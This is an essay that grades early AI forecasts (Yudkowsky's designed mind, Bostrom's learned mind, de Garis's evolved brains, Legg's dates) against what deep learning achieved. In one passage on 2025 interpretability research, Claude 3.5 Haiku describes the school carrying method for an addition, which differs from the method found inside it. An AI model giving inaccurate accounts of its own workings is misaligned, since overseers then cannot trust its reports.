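The AI learns concepts, such as "wheel" and "folding", from experience and keeps them. It can use a concept to recognise things that fit it and also to alter an image, so it could apply "folding" to its image of a bicycle. A thought combines several concepts for a single occasion. The thought "put a hinge in the middle of the frame" would change the image, and the sense of space might then show the wheels colliding as the frame closed. Deliberation is a sequence of thoughts in pursuit of a goal. If the bicycle has to fit under a train seat, the AI might try smaller wheels, notice that each turn of the pedals now moves the rider a shorter distance, and change the gears.

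Yudkowsky believed that the worst mistake in AI was to program a high level of the mind without the levels beneath it. He imagined researchers who don't know how a computer adds and try to type in every sum as a separate fact. To cover every pair of 32-bit numbers, they would need 2³² × 2³² entries, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. In his story, hopeful futurists blame the failure of "Artificial Addition" on a lack of computing power, much as Moravec and Bostrom explained the failure of real AI.

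He warned that having five levels would not be enough, since they had to be the right five with the right contents. That was sensible advice for a builder, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any five-level program's failure could be blamed on the wrong contents. His claim about simple principles and hardware is easier to grade.

### The case for many parts

In 2002 there were good reasons to hold this view. For nearly fifty years, researchers had announced one key to intelligence after another, and none had led to anything close to a general AI. Brains have specialised parts, and damage to one small region can leave a person unable to recognise faces but still able to read. Scientists had identified more than thirty separate visual areas in macaque monkeys. Yudkowsky was not alone in drawing this lesson. Push Singh, a young researcher working under Minsky, had written a 1996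 paper, "Why AI Failed", that called for a return to integrated designs, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence tragedies*.

The record of failure was ambiguous, though, because the slow computers that Moravec and Bostrom blamed might have caused it. Yudkowsky wrote in the Plan that the founders of AI had used machines far weaker than a modern pocket calculator, but he took this to explain why they had believed in simple theories. It could equally explain why simple theories had not worked yet. No evidence available in 2000 could separate the two explanations, since nobody had tried a simple method with a million times more computing power.

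The evidence from brains had a similar weakness, because a region can become specialised without a detailed inborn plan. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's group at MIT reported redirecting signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual areas do.

### Webmind, Novamente and Cyc

Goertzel put the many-parts view into practice on a larger scale than Yudkowsky ever did. His company Webmind, founded in the late 1990s, built a system of many software agents that worked on one shared network of nodes and links. Some agents handled language, while others reasoned or found patterns in data. The company sold programs for sorting documents and predicting markets, and went out of business in 2001 after the dot-com crash.

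Goertzel and several colleagues then started again with Novamente. Its central store held facts and procedures as nodes and links, each with a number for how likely it was to be true and another for how much attention it deserved. One component drew probable conclusions from this store, and another produced small programs by artificial evolution. The company used the system to control animals in virtual worlds. In 2008 it gave its code to OpenCog. Eleven interns worked on OpenCog that summer, but the Singularity Institute soon lost interest, and Goertzel stepped down as its research director in 2010, as Timelines records. He later began a complete rewrite called Hyperon. None of these systems became a general AI or could do nearly as wide a range of tasks as a current language model.

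*Levels of Organization* appeared in 2007 in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a volume that Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin. The contributors wrote most of the book around 2002, when its working title was *Real AI*. Shane Legg, who had worked at Webmind, suggested the new name. Pei Wang contributed NARS, a system that reasons with one logic designed for limited knowledge and time, which he continued to develop at Temple University. Peter Voss described a design for a system that would learn through its senses, and later sold conversational software to businesses.

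Other chapters in the same book disagreed with Yudkowsky. Marcus Hutter presented AIXI, a one-line mathematical description of an ideal agent. The agent considers every program that could have produced what it has observed, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need infinite computing power, but prediction is central to it, as it is to the training of language models. Łukasz Kaiser wrote about searching for programs automatically, and ten years later he co-invented the transformer. Legg studied under Hutter and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. The simple-principles view was therefore defended in the book by people who later helped to make it work, though not yet in a form that anyone could run.

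Cyc, which Lenat began in 1984, tested a different idea, that an AI mainly lacked common sense and that people could type it in. People wrote statements such as "water flows downhill" in a logical language, and a program drew conclusions from them. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc had about 24.5 million rules and other statements, after well over 1,000 person-years of work. Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, found paying customers, but Cyc never learned mainly by reading on its own. Singh's Open Mind Common Sense instead collected statements from volunteers on the internet, and much of the collection survives in the public database ConceptNet.

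Yudkowsky predicted that hand-entered knowledge would not lead to general AI, and he was right about both the outcome and the reason. He argued that a concept a programmer wrote by hand, even one as simple as "butterfly", would lack the richness of one learned from many examples, and that the most important skill in AI was "knowing what not to program".

### Simple principles and a lot of hardware

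One test of the Plan's central claim is to keep a simple design and make it much larger, as OpenAI did in 2020 with GPT-3. GPT-3 has nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, and also learned by predicting the next token, but it has more than a hundred times as many weights.

GPT-3's results on arithmetic resemble a test of Yudkowsky's story about Artificial Addition. Nobody gave GPT-3 a module for numbers. A version with 13 billion weights solved two-digit additions only about half the time. The full version, about 13 times as large, solved all of them, and 80% of three-digit additions, after seeing a few worked examples. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17, so the model could not have looked up most of the answers. It got only 9% of five-digit additions right, so it was less reliable than a pocket calculator.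 But it had learned a good deal of arithmetic that no programmer had put in, and a large part of the improvement came from size alone.

The program behind such a model can be short. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published a version of GPT-2 in which about 300 lines of code define the network and another 300 train it. Commercial developers use far more code, but most of it prepares data, keeps thousands of chips busy and handles chip failures, rather than defining the parts of a mind.

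Yudkowsky's claim failed. He ruled out simple principles with a lot of hardware, and simple principles with a lot of knowledge, and GPT-3 is close to a combination of the two. He would have a good defence if he had written only that general AI would take a tremendous amount of original engineering. The list of principles behind a modern model is far shorter than a design for each faculty of the mind, though it is debatable whether the list is short, since such a model also depends on a good optimiser, a way of keeping the numbers in each layer within bounds, and reinforcement learning.

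Yudkowsky's related claim that an AI can do nothing with symbols that aren't grounded in sensory experience also failed. If someone replaced every word in a hand-built network of facts with a random code, nobody could tell whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair". A language model starts from almost the same position, because its tokens are arbitrary code numbers. GPT-3 learned from text alone to use the words for hamburgers and chairs correctly, because it had seen each in a huge number of contexts. Yudkowsky may well have been right about the small, hand-built networks he was criticising, but he generalised from them to learning systems with far more data.

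Yudkowsky's mistake is more interesting because he had noticed the property that makes neural networks trainable. He observed that a small random change usually makes a neural network slightly worse but makes ordinary code crash. Gradient descent depends on this smoothness in neural networks, but Yudkowsky concluded that programmers should build tolerance for errors into their code, as one design feature among many.

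Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argues that Yudkowsky's later forecasts reflected the AI of their time, which was closer to ordinary programming than to machine learning. That explains the emphasis on coding, but *Levels of Organization* is also a long attack on the AI of its time. Garfinkel says that he had not properly read the paper and that he chose his examples to show a particular bias, so his essay is a poor guide to the paper's merits. He also says that he knew of no promising later work based on Yudkowsky's technical designs, which is better evidence.

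### Do today's systems have parts after all?

A defender of the designed mind could point out that current products are more than bare next-token predictors. They combine a model, trained in several stages, with a search engine, a place to run programs and a store of notes from earlier conversations. People designed all of these parts and the connections between them.

Yudkowsky offered a good test of whether a part is essential, which is to remove it. Without a heart, a body stops working altogether. A model without its search engine and notes has less information about recent events and no record of its users, but it can still explain a proof or write a program. The tools can't do any of this without the model. Reinforcement learning is a stronger candidate for an essential part, because models are much worse at long tasks without it. But it adjusts the same weights as pretraining rather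 than adding a separate faculty, so the products give only slight support to the idea of a designed mind.

Some models do have many parts inside the network. In a "mixture of experts", each layer contains several blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them will process each token. Designers provide the blocks, but the role of each one develops during training. Despite the name, researchers at the French company Mistral found no obvious division of the experts by subject when they examined the company's Mixtral model in 2024.

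AlexNet is better evidence that training creates specialised parts of its own. Its designers split the network across two graphics chips because it was too big for one. In every training run, the first layer on one chip learned mostly to detect edges regardless of colour, while the first layer on the other learned mostly to detect colours, though nobody had planned this. Yudkowsky had expected programmers to write this sort of early visual processing by hand.

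In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of their models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the approximate size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Later features combined the two results to give 95. These are specialised parts that depend on each other, much as Yudkowsky said the parts of a mind would. But the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it is unclear how much of a model is organised like this.

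The view that intelligence needs many specialised parts, then, was partly right about what a finished mind would contain, but wrong that people would have to design those parts, because gradient descent produced them without a plan. The study of Claude also supports Yudkowsky's remark that a mind cannot observe its own foundations. When the researchers asked the model how it had added the two numbers, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one, which was not the method they had found inside it.

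## The learned mind: networks modelled on the brain

While Yudkowsky was planning to design a mind by hand, Bostrom proposed in 1998 to let a machine learn nearly everything. Programmers would build a large artificial neural network, give it learning rules like the brain's, and connect it to cameras, microphones, touch sensors and perhaps robot limbs. It would then learn as a child does. Bostrom called this the bottom-up approach and preferred it to projects like Cyc because it needed much less human input. Some parts of his plan came true and others did not, so they need separate grades.

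### Rewired brains

The plan would fail if each human ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, because programmers would have to discover and copy every circuit. Bostrom argued that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that does most high-level thinking, does not work like that. He cited an early version of Sur's experiment with rewired ferrets, published in 1988. A 1997 study found that people blind from an early age used their visual cortex to read Braille by touch. Even when a young child loses a large piece of cortex, other areas can often take over its work. The cortex also has much the same layers and connections in every region, and even in different species.

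Bostrom discussed two awkward facts. People who lose the hippocampus, a more primitive part of the brain, can no longer learn new facts, and no other part takes over. Whales and dolphins have much larger cortices than humans but no comparable language. He replied that a small difference, such as an inborn human drive to learn about abstract relationships, might explain the gap in language. He also thought humans had pulled ahead of other apes too recently for evolution to have built much detailed content into the extra cortex.

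The experiments show that one patch of cortex can do another's job, so the patches probably don't need separate designs. That is a narrower conclusion than Bostrom needed, because the design they share could still be very intricate, and nobody in 1998 knew how intricate. He allowed for this, warning that programmers might have to write a considerable amount of the initial structure by hand.

Bostrom was right that a learner with few built-in structures could acquire general abilities. A transformer starts with random weights and repeats the same kind of layer many times, and developers have trained it on text, images, sound and protein sequences with only small changes. In 2020 researchers at Google tested how much built-in structure vision needs. The usual choice, a convolutional network, applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately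 that an edge on the left resembles an edge on the right. The researchers instead cut each image into square patches and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. The transformer did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size after training on about a million images, but as well or better after training on 300 million. With enough data, it could learn what designers had previously built in. Bostrom deserves credit for this prediction, because Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Lenat all expected the opposite.

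Bostrom also guessed that the brain uses very few learning rules, "maybe as few as two or three". As a forecast about AI, this was partly right. Developers train a language model with one rule for changing weights, gradient descent, and two main goals, predicting text and earning rewards. He was right to include rewards, but leading language models don't use the other rule he favoured, Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. He was also wrong that a network would need a rich stream of sensory input, since GPT-3 learned from text alone. Many later models also take in images and sound, but they didn't need them to learn language.

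### Why backpropagation looked like a dead end

Bostrom knew about backpropagation, the method that eventually worked, but passed over it. He wrote that it was fine for networks of up to a few thousand neurons "but it doesn't scale well", because training time rose dramatically with size. He also objected that it needs a signed error (how much too high or too low the output was) for every output neuron. He could not see where such detailed feedback would come from, except in a few specialised tasks.

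The claim about scaling was wrong. AlexNet, trained with backpropagation in 2012, had about 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights. But Bostrom had described the experience of the time fairly. The magazine version of the AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, says backpropagation "did not live up to the very high expectations of its advocates" in the 1980s. If every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, doubling the size of both layers quadruples the weights between them, and a network with more weights usually needs more examples.

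Another problem with adding layers was that the earliest ones barely learned. Most networks used an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than ¼, and backpropagation multiplies the error signal by that slope at each layer. Apart from the effect of the weights, ten layers shrink the signal by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million.

Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped make backpropagation popular in 1986, said in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, that many researchers had then moved to support vector machines. These separate two classes of examples by finding the boundary with the widest margin. They needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a better theory behind them. Course slides from the University of Waterloo list Hinton's four explanations for the disappointment with backpropagation: the labelled data sets were thousands of times too small,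 the computers were millions of times too slow, and researchers had chosen both the initial weights and the function badly. In the lecture itself, Hinton said that the computers were only thousands of times too slow and the data sets hundreds of times too small. The numbers are clearly rough impressions, but the explanations are the same in both versions.

None of these problems is a flaw in backpropagation itself. One way to measure how each of AlexNet's 60 million weights affects the error is to change each weight slightly and run the network again, which takes 60 million runs. Backpropagation calculates all 60 million effects in a single backward pass, which takes about twice as much work as running the network forwards. This efficiency makes it possible to train large networks.

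One change was faster hardware. A good personal computer in 1997 ran at about 100 MIPS and would have needed roughly 160 years to train AlexNet, which two graphics cards did in under a week. AlexNet also learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, far more than earlier researchers had. In the 2012 ImageNet competition for recognising objects in photographs, its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best entry.

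Researchers also stopped the error signal from vanishing. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh showed that deep networks could learn if the weights started at well-chosen values. AlexNet used a function that turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope for positive totals is 1, so the error signal passes through at full strength. In 2015 a team at Microsoft added connections that carry each block's input past the block's layers, and trained a network with 152 layers.

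Training on raw text resolved Bostrom's other objection. At each position in a text, GPT-3 assigns a probability to each of about 50,000 tokens. The error for the token that comes next is its probability minus 1, and the error for every other token is its probability. If the model assigns the correct token a probability of 0.2, that token's error is −0.8, and the errors for the other tokens are positive. Ordinary text therefore supplies about 50,000 signed errors at every position.

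The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* that when computers are weak and data is scarce, researchers can nearly always get better results by building in prior knowledge, so the most general methods look worst just when funders are comparing them. Supercomputers could have run impressive demonstrations years earlier, but finding the right techniques would have taken many failed attempts, and nobody would pay for those on such expensive machines. Researchers could afford to fail repeatedly only once a single gaming card was enough to run the experiments.

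Gwern offers this explanation with hindsight, but the arithmetic supports it. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 could in principle have trained AlexNet in about four days, but nobody then had the network's design or the photographs to train it on.

Bostrom could have avoided his mistake by applying his own argument to backpropagation. He didn't count AI's failures as evidence against AI in general when the computers had only about as much processing power as an insect's brain, but he did count backpropagation's failures on similar computers against it.

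### Did anyone have to understand the brain first?

Bostrom expected neuroscience to supply the learning rules and the initial structure. His "wild guess" was that in about fifteen years, by 2012, scientists would know enough of the brain's basic principles to put them into a computer, without necessarily understanding the brain fully. Deep learning did break through in 2012, but the match in dates is a coincidence, because it used backpropagation, which Bostrom had called biologically unrealistic.

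Researchers disagree about how much AI owes to brain science. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a call for the two fields to work together, credits neuroscience with inspiring convolutional networks and reinforcement learning. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired methods, says that breakthroughs in neuroscience largely made the advances in deep learning possible. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) reviewed the history and concluded that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain and that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

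The history of particular methods mostly supports Gershman. According to *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition*, which is sympathetic to learning from the brain, convolutional networks drew on discoveries about the visual system but also on signal processing. Reinforcement learning grew out of control theory, and scientists later linked it to the brain chemical dopamine. Attention, the central step in a transformer, did not come from the study of brain circuits.

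Bostrom predicted that AI would probably need further advances in neuroscience, but the dates show he was wrong. Around 1960, almost forty years before he wrote, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did their main work on how cells in the visual cortex respond to small parts of a scene. Even if neuroscience deserves all the credit for convolutional networks, AI developers were using old discoveries rather than waiting for new ones.

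The claim that AI needed more brain science largely failed, though it may still apply to abilities that current systems lack. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Demis Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues argue that a better understanding of brains could play a vital role in building intelligent machines. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind with Legg, so he draws on experience of building leading systems. But they also concede that researchers in AI and neuroscience now communicate less than they used to.

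### Copying what a network has learned

Bostrom also correctly predicted that once one AI had become outstanding in some field, later AIs could load its "synaptic weight-matrix" and immediately perform equally well, without repeating the training. Meta, Alibaba and other developers publish the weights of some of their models as files, and anyone with suitable hardware can download one and run the same model within hours. Companies also train published weights a little further for work such as law or medicine. Like Moravec's similar forecast about robots, the prediction deserves only modest credit, since people could already copy any other computer file.

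Bostrom didn't mention that a network's weights can be copied only into another network of the same design. A developer who wants a larger model or a different design usually has to pretrain it from random weights. The developer can train the new model on an old model's answers, but the new model still has to learn from them.

He left open whether engineers could combine the best parts of several AIs, which he thought would depend on how standardised the parts were. This has proved possible in some cases. In 2022 researchers trained several copies of one pretrained network in slightly different ways and averaged their weights. The averaged network was often more accurate than the best single copy. The method relies on a shared starting point, because networks trained from different random weights usually store what they have learned in different places.

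### Scanning a brain instead

Kurzweil and Hanson both wanted to take more from the brain than Bostrom's few principles. Kurzweil expected researchers to reverse engineer it by working out how each region works and then building improved versions. Hanson thought they might not have to understand it. "If Uploads Come First", his 1994 article in *Extropy*, discussed scanning a particular person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, then running a model of every cell on a computer. The result, a brain emulation or "upload", would think like that person. Similarly, someone can run an old game on a new computer by imitating the old machine, without understanding the game's code.

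Hanson returned to the idea in "Emulations Go Foom", an essay in the 2008 debate between Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom described uploading as an extreme version of the bottom-up method and looked to molecular nanotechnology to make it possible.

The forecast that brain emulations would come first failed. Hanson had good reason to make it, since nobody had a theory of intelligence and emulation didn't need one. But training a network on text doesn't need one either, and it doesn't require a brain scan.

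Researchers are still a long way from emulating a human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. They distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from a simulation, which only produces similar outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't.

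Mapping has advanced furthest. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many.

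Proofreading is a large part of the cost, because people have to correct the computer's mistakes in tracing each cell. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading a map of a mouse's 70 million neurons, or $100 to $300 per neuron. At the lower rate, proofreading a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

A wiring map is also not enough to simulate a brain. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) explains that the map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not the strength or speed of each connection or the electrical properties of each cell. A well-known fly simulation from 2024 made up for the missing data by giving every neuron identical properties and multiplying all the connection counts by one constant, which the researchers chose by trial and error. It still reproduced some simple responses. In March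 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body that walks and grooms itself (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026). The model has no rules for changing its connections, so the virtual fly cannot form memories.

Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain model is faithful. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a roundworm's roughly 300 neurons to a simulated fly's body, and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. The trained network could evidently produce good walking from the wrong animal's wiring, so such a network could also hide errors in a model of the fly's own brain.

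According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an emulated human brain is probably a few decades away. Kurzweil's forecast of a reverse-engineered brain by 2029 has not yet expired, but meeting it would take an extraordinary acceleration in progress.

### What Yudkowsky doubted

Yudkowsky rejected the learned mind in the same year Bostrom defended it. Emmanuel Charpentier, a member of the Extropians list, had suggested that artificial neural networks would develop memory, analogy, imagination and intuition. In *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that logical AI and connectionism, the neural-network approach, were both "flat wrong". He wrote that "Thought has to be programmed BY HAND with LOTS OF HARD WORK".

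Charpentier asked how anyone would program analogy. Yudkowsky pointed to Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter's group that solves puzzles such as "if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become?" In 2023 researchers at UCLA found that GPT-3, which nobody had programmed to make analogies, did at least as well as students on puzzles of this kind, though other researchers found that it did much worse when they scrambled the alphabet. Yudkowsky's claim failed, and Charpentier's guess was much closer.

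People still argue about what Yudkowsky thought ten years later, when he published the essay "Logical or Connectionist AI?" He attacked a popular argument that researchers should turn to neural networks because their opposite, logical AI, had failed for decades. He objected that these were only two of many possible methods, so the failure of one was not evidence for the other. He added that neural networks had also failed to produce real AI for thirty years, and that this alone proved nothing either.

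On one reading, he was criticising only a bad argument. He explained backpropagation correctly, said it worked well on a wide class of problems, and praised a running robot controlled by a network of about twenty artificial neurons. Gwern defends him similarly, saying he never denied that neural networks could work and worried mainly that their opacity would make them unsafe. On this account, his mistake was about timing, which nearly everyone else also got wrong.

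On the other reading, he doubted the networks themselves, and his remarks strongly suggest that he didn't expect the method to succeed. In the comments under the essay he wrote, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts." In another essay from the period he mocked people who expected intelligence to emerge from a network because it was as parallel and complicated as a brain. He said a backpropagation network resembles real biology the way a voodoo doll resembles its victim.

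The first reading fits the essay better, because the essay makes no forecast about neural networks that could be graded. The second fits Yudkowsky better, since he said in 1998 that people must program thought by hand, built his plans on that belief, and still had nothing good to say about the networks' prospects in 2008. The robot he praised doesn't count against this, because its builders had given each neuron its own equation and understood exactly how it worked.

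His logical point was sound but limited. The human brain proves that some network can be intelligent, but not that gradient descent will find one. The missing step was evidence that a general learning process can produce specialised abilities without a detailed plan. Bostrom had offered such evidence ten years earlier, in his examples of the ferrets and the Braille readers.

### Shane Legg's dates

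Legg was far more optimistic about neural networks than most of his contemporaries. Since about 1999 he had predicted roughly human-level AI for 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he gave a probability distribution that peaked at 2025, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% chance of a date between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted that sceptics would deny that such AI had arrived when it did. In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how he could be so confident when other experts disagreed. Legg answered that very few people followed neuroscience, AI and computing trends together, and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted they might be unrepresentative.

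Some of the premises behind Legg's dates can be graded. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reported a talk in which Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks (the kind Hinton's group had trained in 2006), and scientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards. The hardware assumption was too optimistic, since even the RTX 5090 of 2025 runs at only a tenth of that speed at standard precision. Legg's forecast that a supercomputer would reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 came true two years late.

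Gwern has argued that Legg was nearly alone in getting the prospects and timing of deep learning right, but partly for the wrong reasons. Legg based half his case on the growth of computing power, which mattered as much as he thought, and half on his excitement about neuroscience. DeepMind has since abandoned most of the brain-inspired research that followed from that excitement, and very little of the transformer's design comes from biology.

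This is fair to Legg's view of reward learning, but less fair to his view of the cortex. He did think that brain research would guide designers, and argued in a 2010 Oxford Martin School talk, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*, that it offered useful design insights. But in his 2009 post he expected neuroscientists who studied the cortex to be of little use to AI for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would instead produce a substitute for the cortex, a layered model that could learn and generate sequences. He was partly right. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, fits that description well, but it did not come from deep belief networks or any of the other methods he listed.

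In 2011 Legg added a shorter-term forecast that within eight years a single system would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. Nobody had built one by the end of 2019, so this forecast failed. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It was one network that could hold a simple conversation, describe pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it could not process sound.

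Legg's main forecast is still open, because its range runs to 2036 and people disagree about whether current systems qualify. He has hardly changed it. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gives even odds that an AI will be able to handle the mental tasks most people typically perform by 2028.

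## Evolved, engineered or trained

Natural selection produced every intelligent creature on Earth without anyone understanding how intelligence works. De Garis wanted to repeat that process in electronic hardware. Yudkowsky thought evolution was a very stupid way to build anything and expected intelligent designers to do better. Both men compared evolution with deliberate design, and neither expected much from training, the method that eventually worked.

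### A billion neurons by 2001

For his doctoral thesis, de Garis simulated a four-legged creature called Lizzy. He evolved a separate small neural network for each of its behaviours, such as walking straight, turning and pecking at food, and others to detect prey, mates and predators. Almost every network he tried to evolve worked, but each new one slowed the simulation on his Macintosh, so he decided he needed special machines. In 1993 he joined ATR, a Japanese telecommunications laboratory. *CAM-Brain: ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (de Garis, 1996) promised an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001.

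The brain would grow inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each repeatedly update their state based on their current state and their neighbours'. Signals would travel along trails of cells and make each trail extend, turn or split when they reached its end. Where two trails collided, they could form a synapse. The sequence of growth signals would serve as the chromosome. A computer would grow a network from each sequence, score the network's performance, and then mutate and recombine the best sequences. De Garis hoped for hardware that could grow a network in about five milliseconds. At that speed, growing 10,000 networks (100 candidates in each of 100 generations) would take about 50 seconds.

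The project still needed a lot of manual work. De Garis had to write about 11,000 rules for the cells in a two-dimensional version, and expected the three-dimensional one to need 150,000. People also had to decide what each evolved module should do and how to connect the modules.

The American company Genobyte built four of the machines. Broderick (2002) reposted de Garis's own account of them in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. Each machine could evolve a module of 1,000 neurons in a few seconds and run 64,000 modules together, for a total of 64 million neurons, though de Garis called it nearly 100 million. Starlab, the Brussels laboratory where he then worked, bought one for half a million dollars, and at first it often cut off the building's electricity. Starlab did not pay the full price, so the hardware designer switched the machine off over the internet. The laboratory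 went bankrupt in 2001, and de Garis had seen his machine run for only about a month.

The forecast of a billion neurons by 2001 failed. De Garis blamed Starlab's chief executive and the hardware designer, with some reason, but the plan also had a problem that money would not have solved. Someone had to specify exactly what outputs each network should give for various inputs, as Goertzel explained in the profile *Hugo de Garis*. An engineer writing ten such specifications every working day would need about 25 years to fill the machine. Specifying exact outputs also meant giving up one of evolution's main advantages, that it needs only an overall score. If engineers know the right output for every input, they can usually train a suitable network much faster with backpropagation.

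By August 2002, de Garis had turned to quantum computing. He predicted that it would largely replace evolutionary methods, because a quantum computer could test every possible chromosome at once. That has not happened. The number of steps in the best general quantum search grows with the square root of the number of candidates, so a chromosome of 1,000 bits would take about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps.

De Garis's general principle did much better than his machine. He argued that "what is too complex to be humanly designable, might still be buildable", since the user of a search process does not need to understand what it is building as long as the score keeps rising. He admitted that the results "tend to be black boxes". Both claims held, and they describe modern language models well, though a different search process produced those models. De Garis deserves credit for both claims because rivals such as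 Yudkowsky expected to design the machine by hand.

### Evolution against design

Yudkowsky described evolution as "the degenerate case of design-and-test where intelligence equals zero". Its mutations are random, and it cannot prepare for a future need. It also tests whole organisms. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) that evolution has to try ten different bodies because it cannot put ten different livers in one body and keep the best.

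His main argument was about changes that depend on each other. DNA has 64 three-letter codes for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so several codes mean the same thing. In principle, a spare code could evolve to stand for a new amino acid, which would allow a wider range of proteins. But the old code appears throughout the genome, and changing its meaning would ruin almost everything unless millions of other changes happened at once. A human programmer who wants to change the meaning of a command can find every place that uses it and update them all together.

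Yudkowsky also asked how an AI should use a fixed amount of computation to improve itself. Suppose it has 1,000 units, and testing a change takes 10. It could use 990 units to think about a single change, use 90 to think about each of ten changes, or test 100 blind mutations without thinking about any of them. He expected blind mutation to work best only for very small pieces of code or very stupid AIs. But he thought that with something like 10²⁵ operations a second, even simple evolution might produce a superintelligence, though probably not a friendly one. LineShine, the fastest supercomputer of 2026, is about 4.5 million times slower than that.

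The prediction that design would beat evolution was partly right. Evolution has not produced a general AI, for roughly the reasons Yudkowsky gave, but neither has deliberate design. His 2002 paper shows how he missed the alternative, training. It classed neural networks with evolutionary computation as generic tools that could solve any problem with a gentle enough slope for the computing power available, although the two differ greatly in how they find the way down the slope.

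### Which way to change every weight

Gradient descent resembles evolution in that it works without planning ahead or any understanding of what a network is for. But it uses backpropagation to calculate which way to change every weight, rather than trying changes at random.

For a network with a billion weights, testing each weight separately would take a billion and one runs, including one with no change. Backpropagation does the same job with about as much computation as three runs. If a run takes a millisecond, a single update would take about eleven and a half days with the first method and three milliseconds with backpropagation. At that rate, 100,000 updates would take more than 3,000 years with the first method and five minutes with backpropagation.

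An alternative that takes less computation is to change all the weights at once in a random direction. Two runs, one with a step forwards and one with a step back, show how steeply the error changes along that line. The resulting estimate of the steepest direction is right on average but extremely noisy, because with *n* weights a random direction is usually almost at right angles to the steepest one, and its slope is only about 1/√*n* as great. For a billion weights that is about 1/32,000. Averaging the results from *k* random directions improves the fraction to about √(*k*/*n*). A thousand directions therefore take 2,000 runs and yield a direction about a thousandth as steep as the one that backpropagation finds with the computation of three runs.

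Gradient descent can also make dependent changes together, which Yudkowsky thought required a designer. In a tiny network, a signal of 1 might pass through two weights, *a* and *b*, so that the output is *a* × *b*. Each weight is useless without the other, like a lens without a retina. Both start at 0.1, and the output should be 1. If the error is (1 − *ab*)², the slope for each weight is −2 × 0.99 × 0.1 = −0.198, so gradient descent raises both. With a step size of 0.25, both weights reach 0.998 after eight updates, and the output is 0.997.

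If both weights start at exactly zero, however, both slopes are zero and gradient descent never changes either weight, though a designer would see immediately that raising the two together would help. Gradient descent, like evolution, can therefore miss changes that help only in combination. Large networks mostly avoid this problem because they start with random weights and have so many of them that there is nearly always some way to reduce the error.

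Ordinary backpropagation also needs smooth slopes, which ordinary program code does not have. De Garis's later machines could not use it either, because their signals were only on or off. Evolution can work with anything a computer can score.

### Mutations from a language model

That is why evolutionary search is still used mainly in work on programs. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, a person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes a modified version, which the computer runs and scores. The better versions join the pool for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It also improved the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

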